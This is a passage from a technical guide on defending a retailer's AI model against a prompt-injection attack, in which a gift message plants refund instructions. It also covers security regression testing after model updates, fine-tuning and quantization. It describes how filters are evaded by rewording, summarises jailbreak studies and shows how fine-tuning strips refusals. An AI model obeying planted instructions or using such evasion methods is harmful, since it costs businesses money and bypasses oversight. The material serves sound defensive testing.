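5. **Check honest requests.** These should include some that resemble the attack, such as a question about a gift that arrived broken.
6. **Add the case to the permanent test suite.** The original message, the variants and the honest requests all go in.

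Suppose that the engineers first try a filter that deletes the phrases "issue a refund" and "refund this order" from gift messages. They then try a different repair, in which the application stops sending gift messages to the model at all:

| Test | Before | Phrase filter | No gift messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message: refunds paid | 24 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Unseen variants that got at least one refund | 22 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
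| Honest requests handled correctly | 92 of 100 | 91 of 100 | 84 of 100 |

The filter stops the original message every time, but the small drop among the variants could be due to chance. The second repair stops them all, and the engineers can confirm why by checking that the text sent to the model no longer contains the gift message. With this repair, customers can no longer ask the assistant what their message says, but the retailer can show it on the order page.

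The number of times engineers repeat an attack after a fix should depend on how often it worked before. If it worked only 1% of the time, they would need to see about 300 failed attempts in a row.

### Why a repair can pass its test and fail in use

The phrase filter is overfitted, meaning it fits the known attack too closely to stop similar ones. The engineer read the message, deleted its most suspicious words and tested the filter on the same words. An attacker can get past it by writing "return the money", using French or splitting the phrase over two lines. LiteLLM's search for forbidden code failed for the same reason.

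Retraining can have this problem too, since a model may learn only the style of the attacks in its training data. Testing on more prompts from the same generator wouldn't reveal this, so the test needs variants from a different source, such as a person or another attacking model.

The engineers should keep some variants of the attack hidden from whoever makes the repair. If a hidden variant succeeds and they use it to improve the filter, it becomes a known attack. It still belongs in the permanent test suite, but someone has to write new hidden variants for the next check.

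A repair can also pass because the test defines failure too narrowly. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* found a defence with an attack success rate of zero that still let an agent take an action outside its permitted scope. The retailer's test might count only refunds of £13.47, the amount in the planted instruction, and miss a refund of £12. After each run, the engineers should compare everything the assistant did with what the honest customer asked for.

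### Whom to tell

The retailer can repair its own refund tool without telling other companies. If it finds a new flaw in its gateway, it should first confirm that the attack works, so that the gateway's developers don't have to investigate a false alarm, and then report it to them privately. Finders usually keep a flaw secret for 90 days or until a patch is available, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). Any legal deadline for reporting to authorities is separate.

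It can be hard to know where to report a weakness in a model. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that they accept reports of different problems, collect different information and rarely pass reports to other companies that may be affected. A jailbreak that works on one provider's model may work on another's, so the finder may have to fill in several forms. The researchers built a form that can send one report to many recipients.

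Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and the user's location, but most forms ask only for the model's name. The retailer should include all four, along with the exact messages, the settings and the number of successes and attempts, because "24 refunds in 200 runs" is much more useful to the provider than "It refunded me once".

### Justifying a claim that a product is not affected

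Customers and auditors may ask about a flaw that their own scanner has found in the retailer's SBOM. A company can answer with a VEX statement (short for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), a machine-readable record of whether a flaw affects a particular product. Its status can be affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. A claim of "not affected" needs a reason, and each of the standard reasons needs different evidence:

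| Reason | Evidence | What could make it untrue later |
|---|---|---|
| The component is absent | An inventory of the finished product, including copied code | A new dependency |
| The faulty code is absent | The build settings and the contents of the installed package | A different build |
| The faulty code never runs | A trace of every route by which the product could call it | A new feature |
| An attacker can't control the input that triggers the flaw | A list of everyone who can supply that input | A new source of outside text |
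| An existing protection blocks the attack | A failed attack with the protection on, and a successful one with it off | A changed setting |

The retailer could state that the faulty code in the image library never runs. That may become false if the retailer later lets customers send photographs of broken goods and uses the library to open them, even though the library's version is the same. The statement should therefore name the product version and settings that the engineers checked.

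Failed attacks alone can't show that a jailbreak doesn't affect an assistant, because another wording might work. A retailer could say that an attack designed to make agents delete files doesn't affect its assistant if the assistant can't delete files. For an attack aimed at refunds, the retailer should report its tests, how often the attack succeeded, and the limits that the refund tool enforces.

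## How updates change a product's security

The retailer's engineers stopped sending gift messages to the model and showed that the repair works. Suppose that, three months later, a colleague adds a feature for returning presents and passes the whole order record to the model, gift message included. The old attack works again, although nobody meant to undo the repair. Updates can weaken the assistant in many other ways:

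| Change | How it can weaken the assistant |
|---|---|
| New model version | Training changes how the model responds to every prompt, including attacks it used to resist |
| Unannounced change by the provider | The model or the software around it changes, and nobody knows to test again |
| Fine-tuning | Extra training on harmless examples makes refusals less likely |
| Compression of the weights | Rounding the weights turns some refusals into compliance |
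| Edited system prompt | A new sentence weakens or contradicts a rule |
| New documents | A document contains a hidden instruction, or pushes a useful rule out of the search results |
| New tool | An attack that used to achieve nothing can now do harm |
| Library upgrade | The new version has a new flaw, or changes a setting or the text that reaches the model |

Changes to the model are the hardest to review because nobody can compare the old and new weights and work out which attacks will now succeed. An engineer reviewing application code can read the lines that changed.

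### Negative flips

A negative flip is a test case that the old version passed and the new version fails. Suppose the engineers send the assistant the same 500 attacks before and after a model update, and count each successful attack as a failure:

| | New version fails | New version passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version failed | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Old version passed | 12 | 468 | 480 |
| Total | 20 | 480 | 500 |

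The failure rate is 4% both before and after the update. The update fixed 12 failures, but 12 attacks that the old version resisted now succeed, and these make up more than half of the current failures. If the fixed failures were rude replies and the new ones are false refunds, the update has made the assistant worse.

Some flips happen without any update. Suppose 40 of the 500 attacks each succeed half the time and the others never do. About 20 attacks would succeed in each of two runs of the same version, and on average ten attacks would flip in each direction between the runs. Twelve flips would then be little evidence that the update had done anything, unless the same attacks kept succeeding when the engineers repeated them.

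A very small change to a model can also flip individual results while barely changing the average. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three small chat models with copies that stored each weight in 8 bits instead of 16. Kaya gave each model a harmful request and the first few words of a compliant reply, taken from a version of the same model altered to stop it refusing, then let it continue. The 8-bit copies produced harmful text about as often as the originals, with differences of at most 1.2 percentage points, yet the automatic judge's label changed for 3.0% to 10.1% of the requests. When Kaya repeated the test on two of the models, the same weights gave identical text, so randomness did not cause the changes. The slight rounding probably changed an early word in some replies, which then changed the text that followed.

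Most other research on negative flips measures accuracy. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studied six updates of open-weight models on six sets of questions and programming tasks. Every update raised average accuracy, by 4 to 29 points, but also made some previously correct answers wrong. For example, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. On one small set of programming problems, each of the five main updates broke 10 to 17 previously working solutions.

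The researchers tried to use signals such as the new model's confidence in its answer to predict which cases would flip. No signal worked well for every task and update. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 on one set of multiple-choice questions when the researchers already knew that the old answer was right. It scored only 0.59 to 0.63 when they didn't. The retailer therefore can't safely retest only the cases that look likely to break. Many of the signals also require access to the model's internal numbers, which hosted models don't provide.

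An earlier project, *MUSCLE* (2024), tried to prevent negative flips. Echterhoff and colleagues trained an adapter, a small addition to a model, to make the new version more compatible with the old one. This method requires control of the model's weights, which the retailer does not have.

These accuracy studies give good reason to expect negative flips in security tests too, since an update changes how a model responds to attacks as well as to questions. But they can't show how many attacks that used to fail will succeed after an update, because nobody in the studies was trying to make the models fail.

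### New model versions

New versions often resist attacks better than older ones. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods on four Llama models and eight GPT models and found that the attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models. Part of that improvement may be specific to these methods, because developers of the newer models had more time to train against them.

The improvement doesn't always continue. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Anthropic models with the same 7,826 harmful requests and two kinds of attack. In the persuasion attack, an attacking model rewrote the request once to make it sound reasonable. In the search attack, it tried several versions and developed the most promising ones. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed:

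| Result | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, both attacks | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Persuasion only | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Search only | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Search, child-safety requests | 18.6% | 10.2% | 5.5% |
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |

Fable 5.1 was about twice as good as Fable 5, the version it replaced, at resisting the search attack on child-safety requests, but it had a much larger decline on other requests and was worse overall. A retailer would need both the overall rate and the child-safety results to see both changes.

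The size of the decline is uncertain. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may have made the attacks stronger, and claims only to show the direction of the change. Fable 5 also left many prompts unanswered, and an empty reply can't be harmful. Among the prompts that got a reply, the search attack succeeded 9.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1. Much of the overall gap for that attack therefore came from how often the models answered. Persuasion's success rate still rose from 0.7% to 9.5%, which is hard to explain unless the newer model is less resistant. The models were tested without an application's filters, which could change these results.

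Updates can also change the security of the code that a model writes. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, had 32 models from seven families write 380,800 programs, then tested whether each program worked and whether it resisted an attack. In every family, the newest version wrote more programs that passed both tests than the oldest did. Still, 13% of the programs from GPT-5.6 Sol and 28% from Gemini 3.1 Pro worked but were insecure.

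Some mistakes came back in newer models. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never wrote code in which a number could grow too large for the space reserved for it, but Gemini 3.1 Pro made this mistake more often than any other family's newest model. In another task, the newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek introduced a flaw by giving a more sophisticated answer. Code from the companies' older models searched for text exactly as the user typed it. The newest models' code treated the text as a search pattern, which is more flexible but lets an attacker write a pattern that ties up the computer.

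This matters to the retailer if its engineers use a model to write the assistant's code, but it is of little use in judging whether a customer can talk the assistant into giving a refund. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite earlier work by Liu and colleagues, who found that updates to GPT, Llama and Qwen did not consistently make the models more robust to attacks.

*ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) also compared versions of models that write code, but measured correctness, code quality and speed. GPT-4o was up to 50% worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo at loading the libraries and defining the names that its code used. Such a mistake usually just stops the program with an error. The result is a good reason to retest a coding assistant after an update, but it is not evidence that the newer model is easier to attack.

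### Changes that a hosted provider doesn't announce

A provider can change a hosted model's weights, its safety filters or the software that runs it while customers keep using the same address. Customers see only the model's replies, so they may not be able to tell which of these changed, or whether anything did.

The best-known measurement of such drift, by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, compares the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%, according to *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026). Critics objected that the drop partly reflected formatting rather than programming ability. The June version often put marks around its code to show where it began and ended, and because the test ran each reply unedited, correct code with those marks failed. Across the study's seven types of task, some results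 improved and others declined.

A change of format can still cause a security problem. Suppose the retailer's filter searches the assistant's replies for customers' addresses and is designed for addresses written on one line. If a new version of the model spreads addresses over four lines, the filter may stop finding them, even though the model is no more likely to reveal them than before. The 52% and 10% show how badly software can fail when it depends on an exact format, but they are not estimates of how often this problem would happen.

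In 2024, Ma, Yang and Kästner reported that silent updates often made existing prompts work less well, and recommended regression tests and version control. Their concern was performance. For example, a prompt that sorts complaints correctly may sort them badly after an update, with no attacker involved.

Faults in the software that serves a model can have similar effects. In 2025 Anthropic published a post-mortem of three such faults. According to Chishti and colleagues' summary, one misrouted up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and another put stray characters into replies. The post-mortem gives evidence of lower quality but not of successful attacks. Still, a serving fault could also affect security, and a brief test could miss it. If 16% of requests were misrouted and an attack worked only on those, a tester who tried it five times would have about a 42% chance of never reaching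 the fault.

Chishti and colleagues found that Sonnet 4's code for a database function passed all their tests one day but failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suspected that the provider had made an unannounced change, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so ordinary variation between runs could also explain the difference.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on examples of a particular task. The retailer can't fine-tune its current hosted model, but some providers offer this option. Fine-tuning may make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even if the examples are harmless, such as good customer-service conversations.

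In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on ordinary collections of questions and answers, and both models then gave more harmful replies on average. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested how reliably this happens. They removed questions about safety from two such collections, fine-tuned two small models on them, and saved 150 versions during training. They then gave each version 440 unsafe requests.

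Compliance rose substantially in every case, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme example, versions of the same model complied with anywhere from 73% to 82% of the requests, although their training differed only in the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the training examples. A company that repeats its fine-tuning with new conversations therefore can't assume that its earlier test results still apply, even if the new conversations look much like the old ones.

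When Fraser and colleagues trained one of the models on its own answers to the same questions, it lost much less of its resistance. This suggests that most of the damage comes from the new material, not the training procedure.

Models that take actions show the same problem. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models on harmless examples of using websites or writing and running code. They then measured how many harmless and harmful tasks each model completed:

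| Model and training | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, websites | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, websites | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| GPT-4o mini, code | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

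Some of the increase in completed harmful tasks probably comes from greater skill, since a model must be able to operate a website to do harm with it. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 completed four times as many harmful tasks even though it refused more often, so a loss of refusals can't explain its increase. Refusals by Llama and Gemini, by contrast, fell sharply.

The researchers attribute the lost refusals to the first few words of a reply. On the website tests, all of Llama's refusals began with "I cannot". The replies in the training examples instead began with work on the task, so after fine-tuning the model was much more likely to begin that way, and a reply that begins with the task tends to continue with it.

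The retailer also has to check any filter it customises. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) tested WildGuard, a model that screens for harmful text, after fine-tuning it on general questions and answers. Attack success rates rose in 14 of 22 categories, including a rise of 30 percentage points for malware and hacking. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a library of methods developers can use to try to repair such damage. It warns that a higher refusal rate alone doesn't prove that a repair worked, because the model may be refusing everything.

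### Compression

Developers compress models to make them cheaper to run. The most common method is quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a small number of values. A 4-bit copy has only 16 possible values per weight and takes up about a quarter of the space of a 16-bit original. The retailer might compress a filter it runs on its own computers, and a provider could compress a hosted model without saying so.

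Developers often check only whether a compressed copy still writes well. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested that check on 51 combinations of models and formats, with models of up to 7 billion weights. In ten of them, text quality improved or fell by no more than about two points, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 points. The largest drop was in a copy of Llama 3.2 1B, whose quality score rose by eight points while its refusals fell by 68. Seven of the ten used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods. Milder compression, to 5 bits or more, changed refusals by less than three points.

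Kadadekar also compared every measure of quality with every measure of safety. For all 36 pairs, the two measures moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others. This inconsistency is the strongest reason not to use an accuracy test in place of a security test after an update.

Compression can also make a model refuse more. In Kaya's 4-bit results, the compressed copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original. The copy refused 54 prompts that the original had complied with, but it also complied with 13 that the original had refused, which are negative flips despite the clear overall improvement. It also refused more harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks, which suggests that it had become more cautious without getting better at recognising harm.

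Qwen2.5-3B changed in the other direction, but only when Kaya supplied the beginning of a compliant reply. In that test, its 4-bit copy continued with harmful text 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. A third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

Kaya then tested whether any errors as large as the rounding errors would have the same effect. Random errors of that size had almost no effect on average, whereas reversing the rounding errors reversed the direction of the change. The effect therefore depends on exactly how each weight was rounded, so two 4-bit copies of one model can behave differently. The Q4_K_M format, for example, did not noticeably change Llama or Qwen2.5 in Kaya's tests, and it changed refusals by less than three points in Kadadekar's.

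*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) also found that the format matters. One 4-bit copy of a Qwen3-4B model complied with 53.7% of deceptive requests, compared with 42.7% for the original, and with 19.0% of unsafe ones, compared with 14.7%. Two copies in other formats complied with unsafe requests slightly less often than the original did. Each test had only 300 requests, so the differences of a few points could be due to chance.

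Pruning also shrinks a model, by removing some of its weights. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) reports that refusals in a small Llama model eroded by 9% when 10% of its weights were removed, and by 14% when 20% were removed. All of these compression results come from small models, and the much larger ones that providers host may be more sensitive to compression or less.

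### Changes around the model

The assistant can become less secure even if the model doesn't change. A manager might ask for a new line in the system prompt, such as "Do whatever you can to keep unhappy customers". The model may then give more weight to a customer's complaint than to the refund rules. An engineer might also shorten the prompt to save money and delete a warning about instructions in documents.

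There is some evidence that such warnings matter. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 41,824 attempts to plant instructions for agents based on 19 models. Strengthening the agents' own instructions was the most effective single defence tested, although its effect on ordinary work varied between models. Removing the stronger instructions would presumably undo the benefit. More capable models were not automatically more resistant, so a model upgrade may not make up for a weaker prompt.

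Even an edit that has nothing to do with security can affect an attack, so one that failed with the old system prompt may work with the new one. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) describes tests that kept the model and the jailbreak fixed and changed only the surrounding context. The researchers conclude that a success rate measured in one plain context gives an incomplete picture.

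New documents can make a product less secure even when none of them contains an attack. Suppose the document search gives the model the five most relevant passages, and one of them says that customers must send back a broken kettle before getting a refund. The retailer adds 40 product guides that mention broken kettles, and that passage drops to sixth place. The model no longer receives the rule and starts approving refunds for kettles that nobody has returned. A search for hidden instructions would find nothing.

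A new tool can raise the risk without changing any attack success rate. For example, the model might follow 6% of planted instructions both before and after the engineers connect a tool that changes delivery addresses. But an attacker who could previously get only a small refund can now redirect someone's parcel. After the gift-message repair, the assistant had four sources of outside text and three actions, so the engineers had 12 combinations to consider. A tool from a new supplier adds both a source and an action, which raises the total to 20.

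Library upgrades usually improve security, as the LiteLLM fixes did. Sometimes the benefit comes from a changed setting, as when vLLM switched to a newer engine. But an upgrade can also install malicious code, as the two compromised LiteLLM releases did, or restore a default that the engineers had deliberately changed.

An upgrade can also change the prompt. Software that runs open-weight models uses a chat template, a pattern that adds markers and sometimes other text around each message. Llama's template can insert a date, and Kaya had to keep that date constant so that the tests were comparable. If an upgrade changes the template, the model's input changes for every customer, even though the engineers have edited neither the system prompt nor the model.

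## Building and running regression tests after an update

The engineers could have caught the returning gift-message attack before any customer used it. They had added the attack to their permanent test suite when they repaired it, but nobody ran the suite before the feature for returning presents went live. The retailer needs a procedure that starts whenever the product changes:

1. The engineers check the change against a list of triggers.
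2. They work out which of their security claims it could make false.
3. They run a frozen set of tests, which contains past failures and the product's core rules.
4. They run a fresh set of new attacks.
5. They compare the old and new versions case by case.
6. They apply release gates, which are rules, fixed in advance, that block an update whose results miss a threshold.
7. They release the update in stages, with a way to return to the old version.

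Much of regression testing for AI software comes from ordinary software engineering. NASA's *SWE-191*, a rule in the agency's software handbook, requires project managers to show through regression testing that a change has introduced no defects or security vulnerabilities.

### Triggers and the claims they affect

*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) proposes running the frozen set automatically after a change to the model, the provider, the prompts or how the search ranks documents, or after a major update to the documents. The framework is for products such as clinical research software, whose owners may have to show auditors how they tested each change. The retailer also needs to run the set after it adds a tool or filter, widens a permission, or upgrades the gateway or another library, and after a new attack is published.

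Adding 40 ordinary product guides can be enough to push a refund rule out of the search results, so waiting for a major update before retesting the document search is a poor rule. The engineers can instead run a small test every night that sends ten common refund questions to the search and checks that it still returns the passages containing the rules. The test costs almost nothing because it doesn't use the hosted model.

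NASA's handbook then calls for a change-impact analysis, in which engineers trace each change to the requirements it could affect. The retailer can do this with a table of its security claims:

| Claim | What it depends on | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The refund tool never pays more than £100 per order without approval | Tool's code, order database | Bad requests sent directly to the tool |
| Gift messages never reach the model | Application code | Inspection of the text sent to the model |
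| The model receives the refund rules when it needs them | Documents, search model, ranking | Nightly search test |
| Planted instructions rarely cause a refund request | Hosted model, system prompt, documents, tool descriptions | Planted documents |
| Replies never contain another customer's details | Hosted model, system prompt, permissions, filters | Customer-data attacks |
| Strangers can't use the gateway | Gateway's version and settings | Version check, invented keys and tokens |

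The feature for returning presents changed the application code, so the second row would have led the engineers to the right test. A model update affects the fourth and fifth rows but not the first, because the tool's code applies the same limits to every request from the model.

The table's accuracy depends on how well its authors know the product. The colleague who wrote the new feature may not have known that an order record includes the gift message. A few critical tests should therefore run after every change, even when the table doesn't list them. NASA likewise requires engineers to repeat the safety tests for safety-critical code even after minor changes.

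### Pinning the model's version

Pinning means requesting one exact version of a component instead of whichever is newest. If the retailer pins its hosted model, it can choose when to update, and can run the old and new versions side by side.

The model name in the request determines whether the model is pinned. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each full model name refers to one fixed set of weights, but shorter names for some older models point to the latest dated version. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that the company changed the model behind the name `chat-latest` four times between late June and late November 2026, so a retailer using that name would have received each new model without editing anything. OpenAI recommends other models for production use.

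Parts of an AI system can still change after a customer pins the model version. Anthropic warns that its request routing, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change while the weights stay the same. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images. The models' names did not change, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

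Pinned model versions also expire. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three for specialised variants, while previews may get only two weeks. But its list of upcoming retirements gives GPT-4.1 only three months' notice, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. The retailer should therefore be able to test and adopt a replacement in less than the six months the general policy implies.

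Customers who use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud choose one of three policies, which Microsoft's *model versions* describes:

| Policy | When a new default version appears | When the current version retires |
|---|---|---|
| Opt out of upgrades | Nothing changes | The assistant stops working |
| Upgrade to each new default | The model changes | The model changes |
| Upgrade when the current version expires | Nothing changes | The model changes |

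For an assistant that can pay refunds, opting out is probably the best choice. If the engineers miss the deadline, customers have to contact staff until the assistant works again. Under the third policy, missing the deadline would leave an untested model handling refund requests.

### Watching a model that can change without notice

Some services offer only a model name whose underlying version can change, and a provider can change the filters on even a pinned model. The retailer therefore needs to run tests on a schedule as well as after known changes. It could run the tests for its ten most serious past failures every night and the whole frozen set once a week. With only the weekly run, a harmful change could go unnoticed for seven days.

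Researchers have also developed cheap ways to detect changes in hosted models. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints (addresses at which providers serve models). The endpoints returned log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each of several possible next words or word fragments. These values vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers compared 24-hour averages and looked for large jumps. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Two providers replied to questions about earlier suspected changes, but both declined to give details.

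At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year. However, the researchers got log probabilities from only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting model changes using only the text of replies. The researchers send many very short prompts three times each, at the setting that makes replies vary least, and keep the prompts that still get different answers. For these prompts, two answers are almost equally likely, so even a slight change to the model can make one of them disappear. The researchers collected 50 reference answers per prompt, then three new ones each day. Over 23 days they found eight lasting changes on 53 endpoints. One matched a public changelog entry showing that the provider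 had replaced a Mistral model with an entirely different one.

Neither method shows what changed or whether the model became less secure. A new safety filter that acts only on hostile prompts might not affect the reply to "x". The retailer can use these checks to decide when to run the full suite early, but they can't replace the scheduled runs. They also don't suit every model. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra doesn't return log probabilities or let customers adjust how much its replies vary.

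After an unannounced change, the old version is usually gone, so engineers can compare the new results only with saved ones. This is a good reason to keep every full reply and not just its label.

### The frozen set and the fresh set

Zhou builds the frozen set from core tasks and earlier failures, and checks whether each reply still obeys the rules, even if the wording differs. The retailer's set would include the gift message and its variants, the repeated refunds on the coffee machine, the planted documents and the honest requests. For each case, the engineers freeze the exact messages, the documents, the starting state of the orders and the evaluator. If they must correct a case, they give the set a new version number and rerun it on the old product.

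*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a paper on judging deployed AI systems by their costs and risks, recommends testing each update on both a persistent set and a fresh set. The fresh set contains attacks that nobody has used to improve the product.

The engineers should run the fresh attacks on both versions. If 8% of the attacks succeed against the new version and nobody has tried them on the old one, the engineers can't tell whether the update weakened the assistant or the attacks are better than last quarter's. The engineers then add the successful attacks to the frozen set.

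Release notes are a good source of new test cases. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) studied programs that language models had repaired after a software interface changed. Automatic tests determined which repairs were released. When the tests used typical inputs, 41% of the wrong repairs were released. Adding one input that exercised the documented change reduced this to 6.5%. The researchers suggest asking a separate model to write a few unusual inputs from the release notes.

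The study is about faulty code, but its lesson is also useful for security testing. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it announced that the model could continue working while an application was still running a tool. An engineer who read this could test whether the model can send a second refund request for the same order before the first has finished, and whether the tool pays both.

### Comparing two versions

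Because an average can hide negative flips, the engineers need to compare the versions case by case. Abbas and colleagues propose a simple drift statistic as a first look:

D = the share of requests x for which g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)

Here g is the type of outcome that a version of the product chooses for a request, such as answering, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. The retailer might get this result from 1,000 test requests:

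| Old outcome | New outcome | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Same as before | 970 |
| Refund requested | Passed to staff | 18 |
| Answer only | Refund requested | 12 |

D is 30 ÷ 1,000, or 3%. The engineers should read those 30 cases, because D alone doesn't show that the update is bad. The 18 may show that the new version is more careful, or that it is delaying honest customers. The 12 new refund requests are more urgent.

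As Abbas and colleagues point out, the statistic can't detect a change in content when the type of outcome stays the same. D counts a case as unchanged even if the old version requested a refund of £40 and the new one requests £90, or if the answer now contains another customer's address. The engineers need their ordinary evaluators to find these failures.

Random variation also affects D, so the engineers should first measure D between two runs of the old version. The paper reports no experiments, so it gives no evidence about what value of D should cause concern.

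The next comparison is between failure rates. Suppose the old version fails 2% of attack tests and the engineers want to detect a rise to 4%. They choose a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and want an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If they use separate random samples of attacks for the two versions, the number needed for each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

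The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The retailer's scan has only 500 prompts, so it could easily miss a doubling of the failure rate.

Running the same cases on both versions gives a more sensitive test, because some attacks are harder to resist than others and this difference cancels out. Only the cases whose result changed matter. In a set of 1,000, say that 15 cases newly fail, five no longer fail and ten fail both times. If the update made no difference, each of the 20 changed cases would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 is

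p = 2 × (chance of 15 or more heads in 20 tosses) ≈ 0.04

This is the exact form of McNemar's test. If the engineers ignored the pairing and compared only the totals (15 failures against 25), they would get a p-value of about 0.11 and might dismiss the change.

The calculation counts each case once, even if the engineers run the attack 20 times. They can decide in advance that a case fails if, for example, the attack succeeds in any of those runs.

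Test cases for serious failures need many runs because a failure may be rare. If an attack succeeds 5% of the time, engineers need 59 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once, because the chance that it fails in all 59 is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%.

### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

Suppose the engineers test 300 attacks on each version, using separate samples. The old version fails six (2%) and the new version fails nine (3%). The difference isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two versions are equally secure. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 1.5 percentage points to a rise of about 3.5, so the results are consistent with an improvement and also with a failure rate that has more than doubled. A smaller test would be even less likely to find a significant difference, so treating a non-significant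 result as evidence of equal security would reward engineers for testing less.

The engineers can avoid this by setting a margin before the test, which is the largest rise in failures they would accept. The update passes only if the whole confidence interval is below that margin. With a margin of one point, there are three possible results:

| 95% interval for the change in failures | Result |
|---|---|
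| −0.6 to +0.7 points | Pass |
| −1.5 to +3.5 points | Inconclusive |
| +1.2 to +4.0 points | Fail |

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing AI agents, also uses three verdicts. After an inconclusive result, engineers should run more cases or keep the old version.

A narrower margin requires more test cases. If both versions really fail 2% of the time and the engineers test them on separate samples, they need about 3,080 cases per version for an 80% chance of showing that the failure rate rose by less than one percentage point. For a two-point margin, they need about 770 per version. If they run the same cases on both versions and only 1% change result, they need roughly 800 for the one-point margin.

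The margin should depend on the harm. The refund tool blocks most of the bad requests that a planted instruction can cause, so the retailer might tolerate a one-point rise in those requests. But no similar check stops a customer's address from going out once it is in a reply, so the engineers should block the update if they confirm even one new leak of this kind.

### Setting the gates and checking that they work

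Chishti and colleagues (April 2026) propose gates for companies whose hosted models may change without notice. A company writes a production contract that states how the model must behave, with measurable limits. It then groups its tests by risk, so that good results in one group can't hide bad results in another. If any group misses its limit, a person has to review the update before the company adopts it. In their example, a coding assistant must pass certain mandatory tests and more than 95% of its database tests, produce valid formatting every time, and have no security violations.

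The tests ran on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, each repeated three to five times. The prompts covered authentication code, data validation and structured output such as JSON. Structured output varied most. For example, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. Authentication code was more stable, a difference that an overall pass rate could have hidden.

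In this exploratory trial, the researchers entered the prompts by hand on a website that doesn't show exact model versions, and they chose their thresholds by intuition. With three to five runs, they had only a 14% to 23% chance of seeing a failure that occurs 5% of the time. Most comparisons were between differently named models, so the trial provides little evidence about silent updates. It shows that a small team can write useful contracts and group its tests by risk, but it doesn't show how many bad updates the gates would stop.

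Zhou's framework has a similar gap. It recommends deciding in advance which results will block a release, but sets no thresholds, and nobody has yet tested it across several organisations. The retailer has to choose its own limits:

| Group | The update passes if |
|---|---|
| Direct tests of the refund tool | Every test passes |
| Ten most serious past failures, 59 runs each | No attack succeeds |
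| Customer-data attacks | There are no new confirmed leaks |
| Planted documents | Any rise in refund requests is below one point |
| General jailbreaks | Any rise in successes is below three points |
| Honest requests | Any fall in correct handling is below three points |

The last gate is necessary because an assistant that refuses every refund would pass all the others.

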